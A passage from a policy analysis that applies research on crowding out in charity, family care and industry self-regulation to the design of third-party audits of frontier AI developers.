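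The distinction matters for crowding out because a larger role for the state can mean more public staff, more public money or stricter rules, and each affects private providers differently. If a charity delivers meals, a council kitchen competes with it, a council grant helps it buy food, and a hygiene rule raises its costs but may also make people more willing to eat its meals.

### Whether pluralism covers a retreat by the state

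Critics such as Peter Beresford and Suzy Croft objected that talk of pluralism could disguise a withdrawal of the state. A parliamentary answer from January 1980 shows why they might worry. Patrick Jenkin, the minister responsible for social services, cited the Wolfenden report's point that voluntary bodies had more people working in personal social services than the state did. He said the state's main role over much of this field was to provide professional guidance and a framework within which the community could care for people in need (Hansard 1980). But guidance does not itself provide care, and an old man whose volunteers stop coming may have nobody he can hold responsible.

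Hadley and Hatch could reply that they criticised how the state provided services, and that a government could hand services to local groups while spending as much as before. This is a good answer to the charge that pluralism requires cuts, but a weaker one to the political worry, since a government that wants to save money can transfer the work and then reduce the grants.

People have also come to pluralism out of disappointment with markets. UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute for development economics, wrote that poor results had dampened enthusiasm for market-based social provision. It concluded that neither the state nor the market offered a complete solution, and that community and religious groups had to be more closely involved. Abrahamson, Boje and Greve credit Robert Pinker with a neutral version of the idea, though Pinker recognised that others disputed it. Pluralists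 can therefore disagree widely about how much a government should spend or regulate.

### How voluntary provision fails

Many economists had treated charities as gap-fillers that step in after the market and the state have failed. Salamon reversed the order. He argued that voluntary bodies are often the first to respond to a new problem, because a few concerned people can organise faster than a government can pass a law. The state becomes involved when their efforts fall short, which happens in four predictable ways:

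- **Insufficiency.** People can benefit from a charity's work without paying for it, so many leave the paying to others. A government can tax everyone.
- **Particularism.** Charities favour the causes and groups that their founders and donors care about, and may neglect the rest. A government can give everyone in need the same entitlement.
- **Paternalism.** The people who supply the money decide what others need. Voters can set priorities more democratically.
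- **Amateurism.** Well-meaning helpers may lack the necessary skills. A government can set standards and require certification.

Salamon concluded that governments and charities should work together, because governments are good at raising money and setting standards, while charities can often deliver services more personally. Some free-market economists disagree and want charities to depend less on public money and supervision.

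Toepler (2023), in *Rereading Salamon*, reports doubts about whether the theory is testable and thinks scholars have put too much emphasis on the four failures. The doubts seem reasonable, because almost any shortcoming of a charity fits under one of the four headings, and governments also run short of money, neglect unpopular groups and employ people who lack the right skills. The four failures are more useful as a checklist than as a prediction of what a government will do.

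### How public action crowds out private effort

The simplest mechanism is substitution. *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations* (2017) gives the example of a town that shelters homeless people, which gives residents less reason to support charities that do the same. In the purest version of the theory, donors care only about the total amount spent and count their taxes as part of their contribution. If the government taxes them $1,000 and gives it to a shelter, they donate $1,000 less and the shelter gains nothing. Economists who doubt this prediction point out that many people enjoy giving for its own sake, a motive they call "warm glow". Such people would reduce their donations by less than $1,000.

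Grants can also reduce fundraising. Charity managers often dislike asking for money, and watchdogs give poor ratings to charities that spend a lot on it. A manager who receives a grant may cancel the annual appeal. Donations would then fall even if no donor had heard about the grant.

Public payments and penalties can weaken motives, too. Someone who visits a lonely neighbour out of kindness may see the visits differently once the council offers to pay for them, and may stop visiting if the payments later end.

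Finally, an organisation that takes on public contracts can lose its independence. A charity that gets most of its income from the council may drop work that the contract doesn't cover and hesitate to criticise the council. This kind of crowding out is easy to miss because the charity's budget and staff may be growing at the same time.

### How public action crowds in private effort

The most direct way for a government to encourage private provision is to pay for it, which may let a charity hire staff and reach more people. Donors often find it hard to tell a good charity from a bad one, and *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* explains how a grant could also signal quality and so attract private money. A government may, in turn, reduce its own funding when private donors give more.

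Referral is another mechanism. A public hospital might send patients who need company after an operation to a local visiting charity, which then has more people to help and a stronger case when it asks for donations. Public supervision can also create trust. An old woman who won't open her door to strangers might let in a volunteer the council has checked.

### Evidence from charities

In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) tried to separate donors' response to a grant from the effect of reduced fundraising. They used 39,769 observations from the 1985 to 2002 tax returns of 8,062 American charities, most of which provided social services.

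In the data, each extra $1,000 in grants went with about $25 more in donations. This simple comparison is misleading because a hurricane, for example, makes both governments and private donors more generous. Andreoni and Payne therefore looked for changes in grants that were unrelated to need. They used the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which can influence how much public money its charities receive. For changes in fundraising, they used each charity's debts and the cost of its premises, assuming that donors rarely know much about either.

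They then estimated three quantities. *A* is the change in donations for each extra dollar of grants, *B* is the change in donations for each extra dollar of fundraising, and *C* is the change in fundraising for each extra dollar of grants. The effect of reduced fundraising on donations is *B* × *C*, and the donors' own response is the remainder, *A* − *B* × *C*.

A $1,000 grant lowered donations by about $757 because the charity cut its fundraising. It spent about $141 less on fundraising, and since each of those dollars would have brought in about $5.64, it lost roughly $800 in donations. Donors hardly reacted to the grant itself, giving roughly $40 more. Counting the money it saved on fundraising, the charity was still about $384 better off.

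These figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in donations runs from about $180 to $1,340, and the central estimate rose to $1,262 when Andreoni and Payne added environmental charities. But reduced fundraising accounted for most of the fall in every version of their analysis. They suggest that governments could prevent much of this fall by requiring charities to match part of each grant with new donations. Such a rule would do little if donors were deliberately giving less because of the grant. The study left out charities that never spent money on fundraising, so it can't show how a grant affects them.

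Broader comparisons find less crowding out. *Do government expenditures shift private philanthropic donations to particular fields of welfare?* covers 126,923 people in 19 countries. In countries where governments spent more on health and social protection, more people gave to the environment, international aid and the arts, but the amounts they gave had no clear relation to public spending. The differences between countries could have other causes, such as wealth or religion. IZA World of Labor's research review, *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, also finds little evidence that public spending reduces donations or volunteering.

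These findings are compatible with those of Andreoni and Payne. A grant may lead one charity to cancel its appeal without lowering the country's total donations, because people who hear less from that charity may give to another.

### Evidence from families

Researchers can test for crowding out in families, where nobody raises funds. If public pensions and services weaken family ties, old people should get less help from their children in countries with generous welfare states. Künemund and Rein (1999) checked this in *There is more to receiving than needing*, using a 1991 survey of the United States, Canada, Britain, West Germany and Japan. Interviewers asked roughly 900 people aged 65 or over in each country how often their children helped them during illness, around the house, with transport or with money.

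West Germany had the most generous pension system of the five and spent the largest share of its national income on old people. Rein's earlier analysis of the same survey, in *Solidarity Between Generations* (1994), found that 85% of old people in West Germany received some help from their families, compared with 82% in Japan and 70% in the United States. The gap between West Germany and the United States was wider for regular help, at 56% and 39%. The Japanese figures were high largely because so many old people there lived with their children. When Künemund and Rein left out old people who lived with their children, West Germany had the highest share receiving help.

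They explain this through reciprocity. A good pension gives old people something to offer, such as gifts or time with the grandchildren, and their children help them in return. In the survey, Canadians and Americans who babysat for their families were about twice as likely to receive frequent help as those who did not, after allowing for health, age and living arrangements. The link appeared even stronger in the other three countries.

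This evidence is suggestive at best. With only five countries, some other difference between West Germany and the United States could explain the result. The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether babysitting led to help or whether close families did more of both. Künemund and Rein describe their evidence for crowding in as indirect.

Other studies suggest that public support affects how families help more than whether they help. *Crowding out or crowding in?*, a study of Germany, found that public payments to old people replaced some of the money their relatives would have given them. *The impact of community-based home care service utilization on intergenerational family support* found that people who used home care services received more money from their families but less practical and emotional help. Looking only at money would therefore lead to opposite conclusions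 from the two studies about whether public support replaces family help.

### Evidence on motives

In the best-known experiment on weakened motives, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten Israeli day-care centres for 20 weeks (*A Fine Is a Price*, 2000). After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine.

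Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. Or they may have feared a serious penalty and then learned that the centre would only charge them a little money. Under either explanation, a regulator's low fine could backfire, but only the first involves a loss of goodwill. A 1999 review of 128 experiments by Edward Deci and colleagues found that rewards often reduced people's interest in tasks they had enjoyed, though praise tended to increase it.

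### Applying the theory to AI assurance

Private bodies do the checking in most proposals for AI assurance, but the proposals differ in who pays those bodies and who supervises them.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who pays for the checking | Who regulates the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | A non-profit | METR, which accepts no payment for evaluations | Nobody |
| White House accord | An auditor chosen by the developer | The developer | Nobody |
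| SB 813 in California | A private body designated by the state | The developer, at market rates | A state agency |
| Research centres proposed by the Federation of American Scientists | Outside experts under federal contract | The government | Federal agencies |
| CAISI | Government testers | The government | The administration and Congress |

Substitution is most likely when a government offers the same service as private assessors. If CAISI tests a model's hacking skills at no charge, the developer may see little reason to pay a private firm for a similar test. California's agency only designates and registers auditors, so it does no audits that could replace theirs, although its fees and paperwork could still keep small firms out. The risk of crowding out is therefore a stronger objection to free government testing than to public supervision of private auditors.

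The other mechanisms would depend on how a government designed its support. A non-profit assessor that received a large grant might stop looking for private donors, then run short of money if the next administration cut the grant. The government could reduce this risk by requiring the assessor to keep up its other income, much as Andreoni and Payne suggest for charities. An assessor that relied on federal contracts might also lose some independence. After officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, a contractor would have reason to wonder whether it could publish its own.

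Public agencies could crowd in private auditing by recognizing auditors. A bank that can't judge an auditor's methods might be somewhat reassured if a public agency had examined them. Government departments could also, in effect, refer developers to auditors by buying only from those that had been audited.

Private assurance has weaknesses similar to those on Salamon's list. There is too little of it, partly because an audit paid for by an insurer also benefits a hospital that relies on the model, so each can wait for the other to pay. It also covers a narrow range of developers and risks. Developers, assessors and donors, whom the public did not choose, decide on its behalf which dangers deserve attention. It would be unfair to call the people at METR or Apollo amateurs, but their field still lacks agreed standards.

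A government could in principle correct each of these weaknesses. It could pay for tests, extend them to every frontier developer, let elected representatives decide how much risk is acceptable, and accredit the auditors. But CAISI's small budget shows that public provision can also be insufficient.

Beresford and Croft's objection to welfare pluralism also applies to AI auditing. A government can praise private auditors and call the arrangement a partnership without paying for anyone to supervise them. The White House accord is open to this criticism.

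### Where the analogy fails

Charities help people without being hired by them, whereas developers buy audits for their own purposes, such as winning customers, satisfying an insurer or preparing for a lawsuit. A fall in food bank donations probably hurts hungry people, but a fall in AI audits might be harmless, or even an improvement, if the lost audits were lenient ones bought for publicity. Counting audits therefore can't show whether regulation has crowded out useful assurance, and Andreoni and Payne's $757 figure has no equivalent in AI.

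Most of the people an audit protects are not the developer's customers. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test. Someone who depends on a meal service notices when a meal doesn't arrive and can complain, but a person at risk from a weak audit will probably never hear of it unless something goes wrong. Since such people can neither buy an audit nor judge one, private demand for their protection is likely to be low whether or not the government acts. A regulator may therefore have little private effort on their behalf to displace.

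The evidence from families is even harder to transfer. Parents and children help one another over decades because they know and care about each other, and a developer has no such relationship with the strangers its model might harm. The day-care study may apply better to individuals than to companies. A large developer probably already treats a small fine as a cost of doing business, so it has less goodwill to lose than a parent embarrassed about being late. But an engineer who now volunteers awkward information to an assessor might become more guarded if a regulator could use that information to punish the company.

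A government also has powers over AI developers that have no close parallel in the charity studies. A council and a charity can both run a shelter, so one can replace the other. But if a government forced a developer to open its records to a private assessor, it would make the assessor's work more valuable rather than replace it.

The comparison with charities best fits non-profit assessors that take no money from developers, since they need outside funding and choose many of their own subjects. It fits commercial auditors poorly, because they gain customers when a law requires audits. A better guide to commercial auditors is the record of industries that have regulated themselves, with and without a public regulator behind them.

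## Whether public regulation strengthens or displaces private assurance

Developers buy audits when they expect to gain from them, and a law can raise or lower that gain. A rule meant to guarantee audits could lead developers to buy worse ones, as a small calculation shows.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full audit costs a developer $10 million and brings in extra business worth $4 million. The audit would leave the developer $6 million worse off, so it doesn't get one.

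Now suppose legislators are considering a strict rule that would cost the developer 30. The rule has a 50% chance of passing if developers go without audits, but only a 20% chance if they have full audits. A full audit therefore cuts the rule's expected cost from 15 to 6, a saving of 9. The extra business it brings in is worth another 4, so the audit is worth 13 in total and the developer buys it.

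The legislators then drop the strict rule and settle on a milder law that requires a minimum audit costing 3. The full audit costs 7 more than the minimum but brings in only 2 more in business, because the minimum satisfies some customers. The developer no longer needs to avert the strict rule, so it buys the minimum audit.

Finally, the legislators add protection from some lawsuits, worth 6, for any developer that has the full audit. The extra benefit rises to 8, so the developer buys the full audit again.

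| Situation | Extra cost of the full audit | Extra benefit of the full audit | What the developer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law, no threat | 10 | 4 | Nothing |
| Threat of a strict rule | 10 | 4 + 9 = 13 | Full audit |
| Law requires a minimum audit | 7 | 2 | Minimum audit |
| Same law, plus legal protection for the full audit | 7 | 2 + 6 = 8 | Full audit |

Whether public regulation strengthens or displaces private assurance depends on the design of the public backstop. Small changes matter, since the developer would have stayed with the minimum if legal protection had been worth 4. Another remedy is for the regulator to keep the power to impose the strict rule. If full audits still made the regulator 30 percentage points less likely to impose it, the extra benefit would be 2 + 9 = 11, which is again enough.

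The best audits can also become rarer while more developers are audited. If two of six developers had bought full audits at 10 each before the law and the other four had bought none, the industry would have spent 20. If all six bought only the minimum audit at 3 each after the law, it would spend 18. The public would lose two good audits and gain weak ones at four companies that nobody had checked before. Whether this is a good exchange depends on what the minimum audit catches.

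The example also treats the industry as if it made one decision. Suppose instead that six developers decide separately, and that each one's audit lowers the rule's probability by the same amount. One audit then lowers the probability by five points and saves the developer who buys it only 1.5. With the extra business it brings, the audit is worth 5.5 to that developer but costs 10, so each would rather let the other five pay, although all six would gain if they all bought audits. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this kind of free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation, because the damage from a failure often falls on the whole industry. A threat of law therefore works best when companies can hold one another to an agreement.

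### How the threat of law changes behaviour

The economic theory behind the second row of the table comes mostly from research on pollution. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that because campaigning for a law takes time and money, a company can head off the campaign by voluntarily giving people most of what they want.

In a simplified version, a law would be worth 10 to the people living near a factory, and campaigning for it would cost them 4. If the factory voluntarily makes improvements worth 7, the law would add only 3, so the neighbours don't campaign. They end up with 7, more than the 6 they would have had after campaigning for the law and winning it. Pre-emption can therefore benefit the public as well as the company.

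That result depends on the neighbours knowing what the factory has done. If they believe the improvements are worth 7 when they are worth 2, they give up a campaign that would have been worthwhile. People who live near a factory can sometimes see or smell the difference, but people at risk from a badly secured AI model can't.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used growth in conservation group membership as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies cut their releases as the threat grew. This is evidence that a threat can change companies' conduct as well as their publicity. But membership is an indirect measure of that threat. A place where more people join conservation groups may also have more employees and customers who dislike pollution, and companies may have been responding to them.

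Waiting to see what companies do also takes time. In a model of how firms, activists and regulators interact, *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Delay is a serious drawback in frontier AI, where a model can drop out of the frontier category within a year under Brundage and colleagues' definition.

A company may also hold back from voluntary assurance because it fears what a regulator will learn from it. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) calls self-regulation a "double-edged sword" because it may prevent a law, but if the law passes anyway, the regulator may demand more of companies that have shown they can do more. Anthropic has given METR's staff access close to that of its own risk teams, which makes it harder for any developer to claim that such access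 is impossible. A regulator could reasonably use this as a model. But if it demanded the access only of Anthropic, other developers would learn not to disclose their better practices.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The best-documented failure of self-regulation began in the American chemical industry, which had lost the public's trust by the 1980s, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people think lack self-control, cannot be trusted or are inherently unsafe. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so even careful companies suffered from other companies' accidents.

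In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but chose their own targets. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

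Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to verify the grade. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for failing to meet the requirements, partly because competition law often limits how far rivals can punish one another.

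#### What happened to emissions

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law required factories to report their toxic releases publicly. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in the scheme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill the government treated as an emergency, because simply adding up pounds would have been misleading. The threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared each facility's emissions with an estimate of what was normal for its size and type. A positive score meant that a company was dirtier than similar companies.

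Large companies and well-known brands were more likely to belong to the scheme, as one would expect if they had the most reputation to lose. But so were companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry. After 1990, members reduced their emissions relative to comparable facilities more slowly than non-members did. Non-members had sped up after the scheme began, while members kept to about their earlier pace. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

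King and Lenox suggest that membership gave careless companies a "smoke screen", because outsiders who saw the same logo on every company found it harder to pick out the bad ones. Membership could also help a company defend itself in a lawsuit, because it could say that it had followed accepted practice.

The negative effect is less certain than the lack of a positive one. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test has little power, since it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more fully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier. The study measured toxic releases, so it can't rule out that members improved faster at preventing accidents or protecting workers.

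The industry later changed the scheme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry's representative replied to the research by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. These changes came after the period the study covered, so they don't contradict its findings. They suggest the industry itself had come to see self-grading as inadequate.

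The White House accord is stronger than the original Responsible Care because it calls for an outside auditor. But its signatories also choose their own targets, and nobody is responsible for punishing those that miss them.

### When companies keep their promises

Some companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when this happens at American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

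This complicates the lesson from Maxwell and colleagues. A general expectation that the law may tighten seems to encourage real effort, while a company that is threatened individually may make a promise mainly to escape trouble. Close inspection matters in either case. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. They studied facilities that already had to obey a detailed law, so their results don't show how companies behave without one. Regulators also didn't choose which facilities to inspect closely at random, and may have chosen some for reasons connected with how those facilities later behaved.

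#### Nuclear peer inspection

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, inspect members' plants. An engineer who runs a similar reactor can spot problems that a generalist would miss. Operators also have good reason to care about safety at each other's plants, since an accident at one could turn the public against all of them.

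Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox draw on his work to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, and government regulation limited economic competition among them. It also worked alongside a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice chosen to show the commission its assessment of a member. The commission could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

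A nuclear operator that ignored its peers risked losing the right to run its plant. In this case the regulator appears to have made private inspection more effective, because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could be frank with its members and still turn to the regulator when frankness didn't work.

The evidence on INPO is thinner than the evidence on Responsible Care. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that a few decades without one can't prove that INPO prevented any. There is also no comparison group of American operators with the same regulator but no INPO. The commission's own inspections may have produced some of the improvement that Rees credits to the operators.

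King and Lenox offer a more general explanation. They hypothesize that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by outsiders who can find out how each company performs, such as regulators, independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups. They warn that this information is difficult to get. They were studying one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and think similar research would be almost impossible in many others.

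### What inspections do to auditors

Financial auditing offers the closest evidence on licensed private auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has to inspect every firm that audits a company registered with the American securities regulator, including firms abroad, but some foreign governments don't let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) used this difference in access to compare foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not.

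The auditors open to inspection did better work by several measures. They more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported weaknesses in a client's internal controls. Clients dislike such bad news, so auditors have a commercial reason to avoid reporting it. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* reports the same pattern in countries with and without a local audit regulator, so a second supervisor seems to have helped even where one already existed.

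Countries that keep American inspectors out may differ in other ways, such as how strictly their courts treat fraud. The measures of quality are also indirect. More warnings could mean that auditors became more honest, or that they warned too often to protect themselves.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that had no American listing but used an auditor registered with the PCAOB. They found that these companies' audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, even though American inspectors had no responsibility for the companies. The improvement went beyond any effect of knowing that an inspection might come.

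When an auditor reorganises its training or quality control after an inspection, the benefit probably extends beyond a few clients. If the same held in AI, Californian supervision of an assessor could improve its work for developers in London or Beijing. The result also suggests that a supervisor should visit assessors in person, which SB 813 doesn't explicitly require.

These studies provide much better evidence about the quality of audits than about their number. Listed companies must have their accounts audited, so inspections could not have led them to go without an auditor. Frontier developers can mostly choose whether to be audited. The PCAOB studies therefore support adding public supervision to audits that companies will have anyway, but they can't be used to predict how many voluntary AI audits would continue under a new law.

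### How private schemes can weaken public ones

Private schemes can also displace public regulation by making people less interested in it. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told American voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured the effect on their support for regulation.

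Even fairly modest programmes reduced support for stricter government rules among voters, activists and officials. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. Activists and officials showed the effect even though they presumably know more about such programmes than most voters do.

An experiment of this kind can show that information about a programme changes what people say they want, but not that the programme would stop a law from passing, which depends on lobbying, elections and events. The participants may also have been right to want less regulation if a voluntary programme had solved part of the problem. In other experiments, corporate action sometimes increased support for legislation, perhaps because it drew attention to the issue, though the effects varied by political outlook.

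The White House accord meets the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues saw the largest effect, since nearly every leading American developer signed it. It doesn't seem to have satisfied the public so far, because the AP-NORC poll reported in October, after the signing, still found strong support for a government role in keeping AI under control. Without a matching poll from before the accord, though, nobody can tell whether the accord reduced support for public rules.

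#### Boeing and the loss of public skill

A government can also weaken itself by delegating too much work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to certify designs on its behalf, which saves money and uses people who know the aircraft well. The FAA relied partly on this arrangement when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

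An agency that delegates technical work can become less able to do it itself, and may then delegate more. Engineers who mostly review other people's paperwork get less practice at the underlying analysis, and the best of them may leave for companies where they can do it. The agency then finds it harder to notice a weak certification or to take the work back.

It is hard to say how much of the 737 MAX failure came from lost skill and how much from too little money or too much deference to Boeing. The case is also extreme because the certifiers worked for the manufacturer. An outside auditor would at least not be employed by the AI developer, though the developer might still pay for the audit.

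For the United States, the more immediate danger is that the government never learns to audit frontier models. CAISI can afford few specialists, and California's Government Operations Agency will have to judge which private bodies are competent without auditing any models itself. If public testers ran the most critical tests, as Stein and colleagues propose, some officials would stay in practice and could recognise a poor private audit.

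### How far frontier AI resembles these cases

| Case | Who can check performance | What can happen to a company or auditor that does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The public, but only for toxic releases | Expulsion, which the association never used |
| INPO | Other operators and the nuclear regulator | The regulator can close the plant |
| US audit inspections | PCAOB inspectors | Disciplinary action by the PCAOB |
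| American frontier AI, December 2026 | Mostly assessors the developer has invited | Bad publicity, lawsuits, and penalties under some state laws |

The small number of frontier developers makes AI look more like nuclear power than chemicals. Six companies can watch one another more easily than 130 can, and the Hugging Face attack hurt the reputation of uninvolved developers. But peer inspection would be harder in AI, because developers would be showing their methods to their closest rivals, while nuclear operators could show one another how they ran their plants without losing customers. Inspections would therefore probably need outside staff. Competition law is another obstacle, as the suits over alleged "pacing" have shown.

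Displacement is harder to detect when harm is rare and severe. King and Lenox exposed the weakness of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, by counting pollution that factories released every day. AI developers publish nothing comparable to a toxic release inventory, so an assurance scheme could fail for years before anyone outside noticed. A supervisor would therefore have to inspect the audits themselves.

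AI auditors also lack the settled standards that financial auditors have. If a legislature made today's tests a compulsory minimum, it might fix the cost of compliance at about 3, as in the worked example, and developers could go on paying 3 long after the tests had stopped being informative. A law could partly avoid this by requiring auditors to update their methods and letting the supervisor raise the minimum, which would also maintain the threat of stricter requirements.

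The threat of regulation is stronger in California and the European Union than at the US federal level. But a developer that sells in all these markets is exposed to all of these threats, so its incentives don't depend only on the most lenient government.

### What developers did in 2026

Developers did not cut back their outside assessments as new laws and investigations arrived, which suggests that public action has not yet begun to crowd out private assurance. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to give outside assessors more access in the autumn than they had given in the spring. No developer is known to have ended an outside assessment because of a law.

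The timing doesn't show that the laws caused the expansion. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, and Anthropic committed to embedded evaluation three days later. Anthropic must have been considering such a large step for more than three days, although it could have anticipated the bills. The attack on Hugging Face is at least as plausible a cause, because it gave every developer something to explain. OpenAI then had another reason to act because its main competitor had just made a public promise.

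OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors are dated 16 November, the day California sued the company. The lawsuit can't have prompted them, because OpenAI was already negotiating terms with outside reviewers in October, but the state's investigation, which began in September, may have. If it did, there is some reason for caution, because Short and Toffel found that companies are less likely to keep promises they make under threat. OpenAI negotiated the agreements voluntarily, so a legal minimum can't explain why they were already weaker than Sam Altman's pledge.

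It is also too early to test the third row of the worked example. California's laws don't require any developer to be audited, so they set no minimum for developers to fall back to. Illinois does require annual audits, but it is only one state, and it passed its law in 2026, too recently for there to be a record of developers settling for less.

The voluntary accord could have the same effect as a legal minimum. If customers accept any auditor hired under it, and federal officials lose interest in stricter rules once the companies have hired one, a developer may see little reason to pay for anything better. Opponents of regulation who worry about crowding out therefore have reason to worry about weak industry standards too.

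### Which laws would displace private assurance

The record suggests that a public regulator is more likely to strengthen private assurance than to displace it. Audits improved where the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could inspect the auditors, and the nuclear industry's INPO could turn to a regulator when a member ignored its warnings. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no comparable enforcement, and its members improved no faster than other companies. None of these cases involved frontier AI, and the most direct studies of auditors covered audits the law already required, so this conclusion is a judgment about the likely direction of the effect, not an estimate of its size.

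A law that sets a low minimum and rules out anything stricter still poses a serious risk of displacing private assurance. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would override state law, so it would come close to this if its federal licensing proved weak. A federal law would carry less of this risk if it let states exceed its minimum, or gave a supervisor clear power to raise that minimum as methods improved.

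SB 813 has a different weakness. Legislators dropped the presumption of reasonable care, so the reward for being audited, set at 6 in the worked example, is now unknown and possibly very small. The weaker reward is unlikely to displace private audits, but it won't do much to encourage them either. A presumption limited to what the auditor had examined would restore part of the reward.

Governments could learn whether supervision strengthens or displaces private assurance by introducing it in stages. PCAOB inspections reached different companies at different times, and *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) uses those differences to study how public oversight affects investors' trust in company accounts. There are so few frontier developers that a similar study in AI would have to compare individual audits by how many days the auditors had, which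 records they read, and whether they could publish. If supervision strengthens private assurance, these conditions should improve first for the assessors who are supervised first.

An earlier test will come in 2027, when OpenAI should have an external auditor under the accord and Apollo's work there is due to end. If OpenAI lets Apollo's agreement lapse and relies on an accord auditor that has less access, the accord's minimum requirement will have started to displace the better audit.

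## Whether an auditor paid by the developer can be independent

The White House accord lets each developer choose its own auditor, and the developer will presumably pay the bill. This auditee-pays model is the normal way to buy an audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

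### How the arrangement distorts findings

When a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the resulting reports can be misleading even if no auditor lies. Suppose a developer can choose among three firms to audit its coding agent, and one is known to accept vaguely worded claims. If the developer hires that firm, the other two, which might have written harsher reports, don't audit the agent.

Repeat business adds to the problem. An auditor that earns $500,000 a year from a client and hopes to keep it for eight years risks $4 million by publishing one damaging finding. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC (2026) that, without government oversight, assessors who depend on the big developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Some evidence for this comes from credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies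 and the other by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

An auditor can earn more from other work for a client than from the audit. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company, and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. The case can't show how much the consulting fees mattered, since Andersen also had an audit fee to protect. In 2002 Congress restricted what else auditors could sell to their audit clients and put auditors under the supervision of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Three former heads of the securities regulator also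 supported making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

People also move between auditors and developers. Koivula and Tlaie point out that an assessor who used to work for a developer may still hold shares she cannot yet sell, so a harsh report could cost her money. Another may hope to work for the developer later. Both situations are likely in a field with a few hundred specialists.

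The developer also controls access, which gives it influence even over an assessor that charges nothing. It can withhold a document, delay a visit or invite a different assessor next time.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different arrangements produce more honest audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to have an annual outside audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

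The rules for auditors were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

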